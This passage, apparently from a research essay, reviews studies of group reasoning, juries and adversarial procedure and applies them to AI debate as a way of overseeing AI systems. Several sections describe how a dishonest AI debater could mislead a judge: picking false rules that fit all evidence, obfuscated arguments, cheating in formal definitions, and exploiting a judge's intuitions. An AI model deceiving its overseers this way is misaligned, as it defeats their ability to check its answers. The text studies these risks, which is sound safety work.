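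Suppose the group tries the four of spades, which does not fit the rule, and then the eight of diamonds, which does. Any member can now disprove "fours" by pointing to the four of spades. "Diamonds", "red cards" and "even diamonds" all remain possible, so somebody who proposes "diamonds" is right but can't yet prove it. Levine and Smith report that groups often choose among the remaining rules by how many members support each. A correct rule still tends to win if somebody proposes it, because no later card will contradict it.

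Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, compared groups of four with sets of four people working separately, and ranked the people in each set from best to worst. Relative to these individuals, the groups were better at rejecting wrong rules than at recognising the correct one. They matched the best individual at avoiding rules that the cards had already disproved, but did only about as well as the second-best at proposing the correct rule.

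This is encouraging for AI debate, because a debater can win by exposing one flaw without having to establish a whole answer. A dishonest debater should lose if their rule conflicts with a card on the table, so they would choose a false rule that fits every card so far, such as "red cards". The honest debater then has to find a card that fits only one of the two rules, such as the nine of hearts, and be allowed to play it. Many real questions have no further test whose result a judge could see in time.

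More evidence alone did not make the correct rule easy to recognise. As the available information grew, the groups and the two best individuals improved, but the two weakest individuals did not. The groups also disagreed more, and responded by voting less, taking turns more and proposing more rules that no member had suggested individually. Very few of those new rules were correct.

In a second experiment, Laughlin and colleagues used five sets of evidence and rules and gave the groups more time. The groups matched the best individuals at both tasks. The evidence and the time changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but it suggests that groups in the first experiment failed to recognise correct rules partly because they had too little opportunity to test them.

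Groups can even outdo the best individuals when every proposal gets a reliable check. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Laughlin's team asked people to work out a code in which ten letters stood for ten numbers. On each turn, they proposed a sum in letters, received the answer in letters, guessed part of the code and learned whether the guess was right. The experiment involved 760 students, according to *Three-person groups best for problem-solving* (Jarrett, 2006). Groups of three, four or five needed fewer turns than the best of an equal number of people working alone, and proposed more complex sums. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

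Under "truth wins," a group does only as well as its best member, so it can't explain this result. The students must have improved on one another's ideas, and they could tell at once from the experimenter's answers whether they had. AI debate is meant to do something similar by having two systems look for flaws, but there is usually no one who, like the experimenter, already knows the answer.

### Making an answer easier to check

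Demonstrability partly depends on how someone presents an answer. Niccum (2022), in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, gives the example of Richard Feynman, a physicist on the 14-member commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. At a meeting, Feynman took a piece of the rubber used to seal the booster rockets, squeezed it in a clamp and put it in ice water. When he released the rubber, it did not spring back at once. The other members could see, without knowing anything about materials, that a cold seal might leave a gap, but they still needed other evidence that such a gap had destroyed the shuttle.

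Niccum also describes an attempt by Bryan Bonner, Nate Meikle and colleagues to measure demonstrability in workplace teams. They wrote 42 statements, including one about whether group members agreed on their goal, and asked about 200 people how well each matched the four conditions. They kept the best 12, and another 200 or so people used them to rate a team they had worked in. A manager could use the scores to find out, for example, whether a team lacks information or doesn't listen to its experts. However, the questionnaire records whether people believe they can recognise a correct answer, so a judge fooled by a skilled liar might still give a debate the highest score.

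Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof in Lean instead of relying on anyone's impression of it. In *Liquid tensor experiment*, a blog post from December 2020, Peter Scholze challenged others to do this for a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he still had small doubts about the proof. A team led by Johan Commelin finished the check in July 2022. Anyone with a computer can now run the Lean version, even though very few people could have judged the original proof.

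A Lean proof meets all four of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions. The language fixes the system, the definitions and axioms supply the information, the prover writes out the demonstration, and the checker confirms that it is correct. Persuasiveness doesn't matter because the checker applies fixed rules to every line, whatever the tone or style. An obfuscated argument fails because its author can't write out the missing step. No one needs a second debater to look for errors in the proof.

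Discovery is then the main difficulty, and the formula for truth wins shows that a developer can overcome it by making many attempts. Suppose that each attempt at a proof succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others. A developer who runs 500 attempts and uses Lean to discard the failures has a 99% chance of getting at least one correct proof. A majority vote among the attempts would not help, because only about five of them would be correct.

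People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. A developer might ask for a proof that a program never deletes a user's files, and define deleting as calling a particular command. The proof could then be correct even if the program destroyed every file by overwriting it with zeros. A dishonest system that cannot cheat in the proof could try to cheat in the definitions. Checking the statement is a smaller problem than judging the whole argument, since the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

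Many questions can't take this form. A physicist can prove what a set of equations implies about a melting iceberg, but needs measurements to know whether the equations describe the water in a real tub. People can't prove that one immigration policy is better than another until they agree on what would make it better, and they often disagree about that. Whether an AI system is honest depends partly on how it will behave in situations that nobody has listed, and nobody has a formal definition of honesty that covers them.

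The question METR faced after the Hugging Face incident is mixed in this way. A computer can confirm that a line quoted by the auditing AI appears in one of the 1,300 transcripts, but it has no comparable way to confirm that the AI quoted the lines that mattered.

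## The argumentative theory of reasoning

When a computer can't check an answer, a person has to judge the arguments for it, and decades of psychology experiments have found that people reason badly. *Why do humans reason?* (2011), by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, argues that most of these experiments tested people in the wrong setting. The theory holds that reasoning evolved for arguing with others, and that people who reason alone mostly find support for what they already believe but judge other people's arguments fairly well. If so, this is good news for AI debate, where the judge only has to evaluate the debaters' arguments.

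### Biased speakers and strict listeners

Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" to mean finding and weighing reasons to accept a conclusion. People reach most of their conclusions by intuition, without being aware of any reasons. Reasoning often just defends the mistakes of intuition, although the traditional view is that it exists to correct them. In an interview about their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber remarked that "the idea of a failed superpower makes little sense" (Boyd, 2018).

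Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning can help a person who is alone, but they claim that its main function is argument, because its features suit argument better. Similarly, people can both run and walk on their feet, but the shape of the foot suits walking better, which is good evidence that walking is its main function.

In *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Mercier describes a couple choosing an apartment. Martin prefers one in Brooklyn because his commute would be shorter. Sarah, who prefers one in Soho, replies that her commute would be longer. Martin then points out that she goes to work only twice a week. He could have prepared for her objection, but she might have raised many others, so it was less work to wait for her reply. Mercier therefore expects people to be biased and lazy when they produce arguments. As a listener, Sarah loses if she accepts a bad argument, but also if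 she rejects a good one, so Mercier expects listeners to be demanding but objective.

### How this would favour the truth

The theory implies a truth advantage if five premises hold:

1. Speakers sometimes gain by misleading others, so people evolved "epistemic vigilance", the habit of checking both the speaker and the message.
2. Listeners who relied on trust alone would miss useful information from people they don't trust enough. An argument gets around this by starting from things the listener already believes and showing that it would be inconsistent to reject the conclusion.
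3. Listeners benefit from accepting good arguments and rejecting bad ones, so they evolved to tell them apart.
4. Speakers argue for their own side, but when two people disagree, each one's arguments meet a strict listener.
5. Someone with the right answer can usually find stronger arguments than someone with a wrong one.

Only the fifth premise, which combines the existence and discovery claims, is about truth. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, assert it only for problems whose answer someone can demonstrate. Mercier goes further, writing that when people disagree, the best-defended opinion is "usually the best opinion available". Most of the experiments bear on the third premise, which is the recognition claim.

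### The four-card problem

The most famous evidence comes from the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, showing E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants have to decide which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

The answer is E and 7. A vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, but nothing on its back could break the rule, because consonants can have even numbers too.

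In an experiment by Moshman and Geil (1998), 70% to 80% of people solved the task after discussing it in small groups, whereas only 10% to 20% of people solve it alone. If 20% solve it alone, a group of six has a 74% chance of including someone who can, so "truth wins" could explain the result. If only 10% do, a group would need about 13 members for the same chance, so some groups must have worked out the answer together. Mercier and Sperber report that in many group experiments no member had the right answer at first.

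Mercier and Sperber argue that the others did not simply defer to whoever seemed cleverest, because in the transcripts most people changed their minds only once someone had thoroughly convinced them that their first answer was wrong. Deferring would also have been a poor strategy, since general intelligence correlates with success on this task at only 0.33.

### Arguments against confidence

A group member who is right may also win because she sounds confident. Trouche, Sander and Mercier separated the effect of arguments from that of confidence by printing the arguments on paper, with no voice, face or phrase like "it's obvious". They used arguments from earlier participants because experts might have written unusually good ones.

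In one of their problems, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people say it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

| Experiment | Wrong at first, then read a correct argument | Right at first, then read a wrong argument |
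|---|---|---|
| Three arithmetic puzzles, 42 students | 18 of 40 changed to the right answer | 0 of 35 changed |
| Linda problem | 65 of 166 changed | 0 of 19 changed |
| Linda problem, with arguments picked at random | 41 of 83 changed | 0 of 20 changed |

People who were more confident in their wrong answer to the Linda problem were no less likely to give it up. The wording of the argument did not explain its success either. When the team changed the question so that "impossible to tell" became correct, the old argument for "yes" persuaded only 1 in 26 people.

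The people who resisted the wrong arguments had already solved the problem, whereas a judge needs debate because he hasn't, so the zeros offer only limited reassurance about AI debate. In the version closest to a debate, everyone read one argument for each side. Of the 50 people who started with a wrong answer, 21 changed to the right one, and the other 29 still got it wrong after reading the correct argument.

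Discussion worked much better. In Switzerland, 22% of students solved the Linda problem alone, while 14 of 22 groups solved it together. All 11 groups that included a solver adopted the right answer, including four in which the solver was not the most confident member. The researchers had excluded one group that dropped a correct answer after deciding that "married" and "not married" might not cover everyone, such as widowers. That objection was reasonable, but a dishonest debater could raise a similar one to avoid conceding to a sound argument.

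When groups of French ten-year-olds discussed two arithmetic problems, they adopted the right answer in 14 of the 15 discussions where at least one child had found it beforehand. On a third problem, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, they did so in only 8 of 13, and confident children often persuaded their groups of a wrong answer. Adults can also be swayed by confidence. In a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek, pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems, and in 7 of the 12 cases where the more confident member was wrong, the pair adopted the wrong answer.

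Group members who alone had the correct answer did much worse in Massolo and Traversi's study of syllogisms, perhaps partly because some had guessed. Trouche, Sander and Mercier, by contrast, counted an answer as correct only if the person could justify it.

### Rejecting one's own arguments

None of this shows directly that people are stricter with others' arguments than with their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this by tricking people into judging their own arguments. They asked 237 online participants to answer five logic problems and explain each answer. The participants then saw the problems again, each with a reminder of their earlier answer and someone else's argument for a different answer. For one problem, the researchers switched the two, so that the participant's own answer and argument appeared to be someone else's.

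About half the participants (53%) said afterwards that they had noticed. Of the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right answers.

In a second experiment, 174 people first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote a justification and could change their minds. Writing the justification didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They abandoned 13% of their right answers and 17% of their wrong ones. But when participants saw their own arguments presented as someone else's, those who didn't notice rejected 69% of their arguments for wrong answers and 43% of their arguments for right ones.

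This is good evidence for the asymmetry, but it implies only a modest advantage for truth. In the first experiment, people accepted 59% of the good arguments and 34% of the bad ones, a gap of 25 percentage points. The gap might be smaller for a judge who couldn't solve the problem, because everyone who judged a good argument here had been able to write it.

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover magazine article about the study, raises another doubt. The participants who spotted the trick tended to be better at the logic problems, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The others may not have been paying much attention. That could explain why they rejected their own arguments so easily, but not why they rejected bad ones more often than good ones.

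### How a counter-intuitive answer spreads

For a true idea to spread through a large population, people who accept an argument must be able to convince others with it. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) tested this with 226 first-year students in 12 groups of 11 to 25. The students tried the Linda problem and a problem in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10.

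Half the groups could then talk with their neighbours, while the others could only look at their neighbours' answers. The right answer spread quickly in the talking groups, even when only 2 of 14 students or 3 of 24 had it at first. In the silent groups, seeing other people's answers did not speed up improvement. In one talking group, nobody had the right answer before or after the discussion.

Claidière and colleagues also passed arguments along chains of strangers online. They showed people a correct argument about Linda, chose an argument written by someone it had convinced, and showed that to the next set of people. After eight generations, the arguments were about as persuasive as at the start. People had rebuilt them instead of memorising them. In a follow-up, three fragments, including "Not matter Linda's marital status this would be true", persuaded only 22% of those who had answered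 incorrectly, compared with 50% for complete arguments. But 18 of the 26 people whom a fragment convinced then wrote a complete argument.

The researchers passed on only complete and correct arguments, so the chains don't measure how often a bad argument would have spread. They also found that learning the majority answer did not help the right answer spread, and that an authoritative source made little difference. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a similar experiment in which people read equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect how they rated them. This matters for AI debate, where the judge knows that both debaters argue only to win.

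### When discussion should help

Political scientists have found that deliberation sometimes improves decisions and sometimes makes them worse. *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (Mercier and Landemore, 2012) explains this by comparing reasoning to a pen, which works well on paper but may fail upside down or under water. Reasoning should work well in a genuine exchange between people who disagree, in which one person argues for an opinion, another examines the argument and replies, and the first examines the reply.

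Several things can break this loop. Someone may keep an opinion to herself, or voice an argument that nobody answers. A listener may think only about how to rebut an argument, without seriously considering whether it is right. If everyone agrees from the start, no one has much reason to look for flaws, and discussion may only make them more certain.

Mercier (2016) adds that people have no incentive to argue constructively unless they share some interest, even if it is only that everyone is better off with more accurate beliefs. Sarah and Martin, for example, disagree about the apartments, but both have to live in the one they choose.

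### Objections to the theory

Evolutionary explanations of behaviour are easy to invent and hard to test. Mercier and Sperber accept that theirs might look like a "just so story", but reply that it makes testable predictions. For example, it predicts that people reason better in arguments than alone.

Mercier (2012) concedes in *Some Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory of Reasoning* that good reasoning in groups doesn't favor his theory over the traditional view, because the traditional view doesn't predict that groups should reason badly. He thinks the telling evidence is how poorly people reason alone. But a third hypothesis also predicts this. Reasoning may have evolved to improve people's beliefs by dividing the work, so that one person finds arguments and another checks them. The experiments therefore support the asymmetry between producing and evaluating arguments better than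 they support any account of how it evolved.

Santibáñez Yáñez (2012), in *Mercier and Sperber's Argumentative Theory of Reasoning*, asks how reasoning could have evolved to give people good reasons if speakers make so little effort and listeners often settle for decent arguments instead of the best ones. Mercier answers that the benefit comes from the back and forth, in which listeners object to weak arguments and speakers then have to improve them. This works only if the listener objects, which is why AI debate includes an opponent to raise objections.

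Santibáñez Yáñez also asks what happens to vigilance when people cling to their views. Mercier replies that strongly committed people often reject contrary information without reasoning about it, because they don't want to look inconsistent. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can credit reasoning when a listener accepts a good argument and blame some other part of the mind when she rejects it. An overseer has the same problem whether or not reasoning is at fault, since the judge has still picked the wrong side. In 2016 Mercier listed as an open question whether prior beliefs or trust in the source bias people's evaluation of an argument as they hear it.

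### From human listeners to judges of AI debates

These researchers studied people arguing with people, so applying their results to AI debate is an inference. One difference is that only the judge in an AI debate is trying to find the truth. A debater trained only to win never considers whether its opponent's argument should persuade it, so two such debaters are not deliberating in Mercier and Landemore's sense.

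Reasoning in groups may still help when the participants have opposed interests. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, replaced group discussion of the Wason task with auctions in which the participants competed. People learned as much from the auctions as from discussion, partly because they could see from their payoffs how well they were doing. A judge in an AI debate gets no such feedback on a question whose answer nobody knows.

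Mercier and Sperber name two main mechanisms of vigilance that people use against liars. People decide how far to trust the speaker, and they check whether the message fits with what they already believe. Trust does little to help a judge choose between two copies of the same model, so the judge must rely almost entirely on checking the message.

Training would also make wrong arguments harder to see through. The people who wrote the wrong arguments in these experiments sincerely believed them and put in little effort. One wrote that the ball must cost 10 cents because the bat costs $1. Irving and Askell point out that resisting unpractised liars is little evidence that people could resist trained debaters, and the same applies to resisting these arguments. Training would help the honest side too, and these experiments can't show which side would gain more.

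Mercier and Sperber hold that people ultimately judge an argument's strength by intuition. This intuition may have worked well enough against other humans, who can search through only so many possible arguments. But people did not evolve with opponents that can try thousands of arguments and learn which ones feel right. The other debater can point out the flaw in a misleading argument, but the judge has to rely on the same intuition to recognize that the objection is sound.

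A judge may also lack the concepts needed to follow the argument for the truth. Trouche, Sander and Mercier discuss an experiment in which 13-year-olds did worse after discussing a physics problem. To solve it, they had to distinguish how fast something moves from how fast it turns, and they had probably never learned the difference. The researchers defend the children by noting that people have often had very good reasons for wrong theories in physics. A judge could likewise have good reasons for picking the wrong side in a debate about science that only the debaters understand.

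Even on familiar subjects, a judge who leans toward the false answer may be less critical of the dishonest debater, as Massolo and Traversi's students were of an invalid syllogism whose conclusion they believed. A judge with no opinion may also be less strict than the people in these experiments, because those people were defending answers they thought were their own.

The evolutionary argument gives no reason to expect an AI judge to be vigilant. The model may have learned human habits of evaluation from human writing, or it may accept whatever resembles a good argument. Experimenters can test which by giving it sound and unsound arguments for the same answers and counting how many of each it accepts.

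## Juries and groups whose answers cannot be demonstrated

Most experiments on the argumentative theory used puzzles with demonstrable answers. Jurors deciding whether a man stabbed his friend in self-defence cannot demonstrate their answer, and nobody tells them afterwards whether they were right. Overseers might want AI systems to debate similar questions, such as whether a policy will work or whether a model's account of its own behaviour is honest. When people argue about such questions, the outcome often depends on how many were on each side at the start.

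### The majority on the first ballot

In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago ran the first large study of American juries, published in 1966 as *The American Jury*. They interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct each jury's first vote. The side with the majority on that vote won more than 90% of the time, according to *Jury Decision Making*, a review of 206 studies by Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001). Later researchers have replicated the result many times. In a remark quoted in *A Jury of One*, Kalven and Zeisel compared deliberation to developing a photograph, which brings out a picture already on the film.

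Their evidence doesn't fully support the comparison. Strong trial evidence would produce both a large first majority and a verdict for the same side, even if discussion affected the verdict in closer cases. Juries also often take their first vote after much of the discussion. Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, in *The Hung Jury*, describe a study of 382 felony trials by the National Center for State Courts (NCSC). About 2 in 10 jurors said their jury first voted at the very start, 4 in 10 early on, and 4 in 10 in the middle or later.

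Large majorities also lose occasionally. In the NCSC study, 89 juries began with a strong majority for conviction, and 11 acquitted. Another 71 began with a strong majority for acquittal, and 3 convicted. The minority therefore won in about 9% of these juries, but nobody knows how many of these reversals corrected a mistake and how many introduced one.

Kalven and Zeisel concluded that one or two jurors could hold out to the end only if they had "companionship at the beginning of the deliberations". Similarly, in groups answering vocabulary questions, a member who was right usually needed a supporter. In an AI debate the honest debater faces only one opponent, but if a developer used a panel of judges who discussed the case, the majority could put pressure on a judge who disagreed.

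Juries are more likely to deadlock when the evidence is close. In Kalven and Zeisel's data, 10% of juries hung in close cases, compared with 5% when the evidence was clear but complex and 2% when it was clear and easy to follow. In the NCSC study, the trial judge rated the case as less complex than the jury did in three quarters of trials. Developers who know a subject well may similarly underestimate how hard a debate about it is for the person judging.

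### The pull towards acquittal

Majorities for acquittal are harder to overturn than majorities for conviction. MacCoun and Kerr (1988) reviewed experiments with mock juries, in which volunteers deliberate over an invented or re-enacted case. Hans and colleagues report that juries acquitted 94% of the time when two thirds of their members initially favoured acquittal, but convicted only 67% of the time when two thirds initially favoured conviction.

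In their own experiment, MacCoun and Kerr found the pull towards acquittal when they told mock jurors to convict only if they had no reasonable doubt, but not when they told them to choose whichever side was more likely to be right. Under the reasonable-doubt rule, a juror who wants to acquit needs only one doubt that the others can't dispel. The pull therefore seems to come from the rule rather than from any tendency of innocent defendants to have better arguments.

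Letting a debater win an AI debate by exposing a single flaw has a similar effect, but this helps the truth only if the judge can tell real flaws from invented ones.

The pull toward acquittal may be weaker in real courts, where an acquittal sets someone free. Half of the 10 initially evenly split juries in Kalven and Zeisel's sample convicted, as did 71% of the 24 in a later study by Sandys and Dillehay (1995).

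### Why agreement is not accuracy

Trials rarely reveal who was really guilty, so Kalven and Zeisel asked the judge in each case what verdict he would have given. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of more than 3,500 trials. The jury was more lenient in 19% and more severe in 3%. Almost 50 years later, Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues found essentially the same rate of agreement in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*.

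A judge and a jury who hear the same lying witness may agree because both believed him. They may also read the evidence the same way but disagree because one of them requires more proof than the other. This might explain some of the cases in which the jury was more lenient.

We can learn little about the accuracy of judges and juries from how often they agree. When a judge and a jury disagree about whether someone is guilty, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree in a share D of cases and are both wrong in a share W, their average accuracy is 1 − D/2 − W. The NCSC data give a D of 23.1%, but nobody can observe W.

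| Cases in which judge and jury are both wrong | Their average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| 1.8% | 87% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 20% | 68% |

All four rows fit the same rate of agreement, so a researcher has to make an assumption about shared mistakes to choose among them. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2007) worked from the rate of agreement in the NCSC study without treating the judge's verdict as correct. Defending People (2007), a blog about criminal defence, explains the calculation. If the judge and the jury are each right with probability x, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree with probability 2x(1 − x). Setting this equal to 0.231 gives x ≈ 0.87, the second row of the table.

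The Innocence Project's *Study*, a news item about Spencer's work, reports that "as many as one in eight" juries reach the wrong verdict. But it also puts jury accuracy at 87% at most, assuming that judges are at least as accurate. One in eight would then be close to the minimum error rate, although "as many as" presents it as the maximum.

The assumption that judges and juries make mistakes independently is doubtful, because they hear the same witnesses and lawyers. If they tend to make the same mistakes, both are less than 87% accurate. The judges couldn't have copied the verdict, though, because they filled in their questionnaires while the jury was still deliberating.

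A developer who compares an AI judge's verdicts with a person's faces the same difficulty. If a fluent but false argument persuades both, their agreement will look like evidence that the AI judge is reliable.

### Opposed lawyers and neutral investigators

Defenders of adversarial trials claim that two opposed lawyers will find more of the relevant facts than neutral investigators would. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested this with 104 first-year law students. The students acted as lawyers in the case of Adams, who had stabbed his friend Zemp with a piece of glass after Zemp knocked him to the floor. They had five chances to buy facts with points, at a rising price, and then chose which to give the judge. Half of them represented a client and believed that their pay depended partly on winning. The researchers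 told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and said that the verdict would not affect their pay.

In general, the partisans searched no harder than the neutral lawyers. They bought more facts only when three quarters of what they found hurt their client, about 26 on average compared with about 20. Every combination of lawyers gave the judge about the same number of different facts, between 18 and 20, but the balance between the two sides varied. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of facts that favoured the partisan, or one of the two sides if both lawyers had the same role.

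| Lawyers | Facts as they found them | Facts as the judge received them |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two neutral | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| Two partisan | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two partisan | 25–75 | about 36–64 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 50–50 | about 60–40 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 25–75 | about 33–67 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 75–25 | about 88–12 |

When the evidence was balanced, adding a second partisan cancelled the distortion that a lone partisan introduced, which is the main argument for preferring debate to consultancy. But when the evidence was lopsided, two partisans made the weaker case look stronger than it was, cutting the gap between the sides from 50 percentage points to 28. The weaker side did no worse against a partisan than against a neutral lawyer, probably because partisans with a strong case stopped searching early.

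Lind and colleagues point out that it can be useful for a disadvantaged lawyer to keep searching, because the facts that lawyers find first may be unrepresentative. If those facts are representative, the extra searching makes the better case look weaker than it is. An honest debater with most of the evidence on its side would therefore lose part of its advantage before the judge considered anything. The experiment stopped once the lawyers had chosen their facts, so it can't show how many verdicts would have changed.

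An earlier experiment by the same three researchers did include people making a decision. The researchers led some participants to expect that the defendant had acted unlawfully. This expectation influenced them less when two opposing lawyers presented the facts than when one person presented them all. An opponent can evidently weaken a judge's prior belief even on a question that neither side can settle.

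Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare adversarial and inquisitorial ways of gathering evidence. Opposed parties know more about the case than an investigator does, but each shows the court only its most favourable evidence. An ideal investigator is neutral and averages a sample. Suppose nine tests of a cable put its safe load at 10 tonnes and a tenth, faulty test puts it at 30. The average is 12 tonnes, but a judge who splits the difference between the two sides' best evidence gets 20. Kobayashi and Froeb find that neither method is always more accurate.

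In an experiment, Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues (2000) compared two procedures for bringing out a fact that one party wants to hide. The judge asked the questions under one procedure, and the parties questioned each other under the other. When only the party hiding the fact knew anything about it, the opponent had no more to go on than the judge, and questioning by the judge revealed the fact more often. When the opponent had a clue, and so knew what to ask, questioning by the parties worked better.

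AI debaters are usually better placed, because both can see the same material. But in an obfuscated argument, neither debater knows where the error is, so an opponent adds little.

The opponent may be useful even when nobody reveals the fact. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* uses a theoretical model to compare an arbitrator who investigates personally with one who hears both parties. Hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the arbitrator's own investigation would make her as well informed, on average, as they are, because she can place the burden of proof on the party more likely to have evidence. If that party stays silent, she can count the silence against it, as a sceptical buyer does when a seller says nothing about quality.

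However, cross-examination without suitable safeguards can make a court's decisions worse. Fluet and Lanzi find this in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, where the parties choose which evidence to disclose and a cross-examiner tries to persuade the court that the opponent has withheld something relevant. The cross-examination that Barnes and colleagues added to AI debate is more limited, because it mainly makes a debater clarify an earlier statement.

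### When one of two experts is paid to mislead

The experts in Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), *Nothing But the Truth?*, could lie, whereas the law students could leave facts out but not invent them. Two participants served as experts and saw the right answer before each of a series of mathematics problems with two answer options. One expert earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly, and the other earned the same for every listener who answered wrongly. The listeners knew about these payments, but not which expert was which. They had 60 seconds to answer, and could win or lose 50 cents themselves.

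When the experts could only name an answer, listeners did not generally do better than people who worked alone. They did better when both experts named the right answer, because they took agreement as a sign of truth. Relying on agreement worked only because the two experts almost never lied about the same problem.

In another version, the experts exchanged up to three reasons each, and the listeners read the transcript. The expert paid to help always told the truth, and the one paid to mislead always lied. Reading the conflicting reasons still helped listeners choose the right answer. This setup is close to an AI debate, and the result is good evidence that an honest argument can beat a dishonest one before a judge who doesn't know whom to trust. But a listener can use a good mathematical reason to check the answer, which isn't possible with a reason for believing that Adams feared for his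 life.

A $1 fine for lying also made the experts more truthful, although a successful lie could earn about $5.50. Boudreau and McCubbins found no significant difference between the effects of $1 and $15 fines. Listeners also did better when the experimenters sometimes replaced false statements with true ones. All of these methods required an experimenter who knew the answer. Courts can punish a witness whose lie comes out later, but an overseer can't fine a debater for a lie nobody detects.

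### Facts that only one person knows

Groups can lose information even when nobody wants to hide it. Hastie (2016) contrasts two ways a group can do better than its individual members. Averaging or voting lets the members' separate errors cancel out, while discussion lets members pool what they know. To test pooling, psychologists use a hidden profile, a task in which the best option looks bad to each member but would look good if they combined their facts.

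In the experiment that introduced the method, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates. The best candidate had eight good points, and each of the others had four. When every student read all the information about the candidates, 83% of groups chose the best one. In another version, each student read only two of the best candidate's eight good points, though the group had all eight between them. Only 25% of students preferred him before the discussion, and 24% of groups chose him after it.

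Groups talk mostly about what everyone already knows, partly because a fact that more people know has more chances to be mentioned. If each person in a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People may also see no reason to bring up a point in favour of a candidate they have already rejected.

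Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups did better when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew. Communicating by computer made no difference.

AI debate should suffer less from this problem. The debaters normally have the same material, and each has an incentive to mention any fact that helps its side, even if the judge doesn't know it. In the student groups, nobody had the job of arguing for the candidate who looked worst. But the judge may know something that neither debater knows, such as how a company's staff use a piece of software, and that fact stays out of the debate if the judge can't interrupt.

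### How discussion can amplify a leaning

People who discuss a question often end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with, a pattern known as group polarisation. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied it with more than 3,000 people in over 500 mock juries. Each person read about a case in which a company had harmed someone, rated how severely to punish the company, and named a sum for it to pay. The juries then discussed the case and agreed on an answer.

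After discussion, a jury's punishment rating usually moved further in the direction its members had initially favoured, whether severe or mild. Monetary awards mostly rose, and 27% of juries awarded at least as much as their most generous member had originally proposed. Discussion also made awards for the same case less predictable.

If most members lean towards severity, most of the arguments they can think of will support severity, and each member will hear several she had not considered. This could explain the ratings but not the general rise in awards. Schkade and colleagues attribute that rise to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguing for a higher punishment against a company is easier than arguing for a lower one. If they are right, the side arguing for higher awards had an advantage unrelated to the facts of the case.

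AI debate gives each side an equal share of the argument, which should prevent one-sided discussion. But it doesn't correct rhetorical asymmetry, where one position is easier to argue persuasively than the other. If warnings of danger are easier to make vivid than reassurances, a debater assigned to call a safe system dangerous could do well for that reason alone.

Discussion doesn't always make biases worse. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) found that whether groups should be more biased than individuals depends largely on how close the decision is. For example, suppose a defendant's rude manner adds 10 percentage points to each person's chance of voting to convict, and five people decide by majority. In a close case, if each person's chance rises from 50% to 60%, the group's chance of convicting rises from 50% to 68%. In a weak case, if each person's chance rises from 5% to 15%, the group's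 rises from 0.1% to only 2.7%.

An experiment by Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan (1999) supported this prediction. Information that should have been irrelevant influenced mock juries more than individual jurors when the evidence was closely balanced, and less when it was not. Overseers would want help mainly with close questions, where adding more human judges could increase the influence of irrelevant information.

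### When talking made groups more accurate

The results are better under other conditions. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls, in which organisers bring together a random sample of the public, usually for a weekend. Participants receive balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups with trained moderators, and question experts who disagree with one another. They answer the same confidential questionnaire before and after, and never have to agree on a verdict.

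In 2019 more than 500 registered American voters spent a long weekend discussing five political issues. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) compared them with a control group that answered the same questions without taking part. The policy views of Republicans and Democrats moved closer together, and members of each party came to dislike the other less. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined small-group discussions in 21 deliberative polls and found that the groups did not routinely become more extreme or move toward the views of their most privileged members.

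This is good evidence that polarisation depends on how people conduct the discussion. The mock juries had no moderator, no balanced briefing and no experts to question, and they had to reach a joint answer. But there are no known correct answers to check opinions about immigration or taxes against, so two groups that move closer together may be moving away from the truth. Participants usually answer more factual questions correctly by the end, though they may learn the facts more from the briefing material than from one another.

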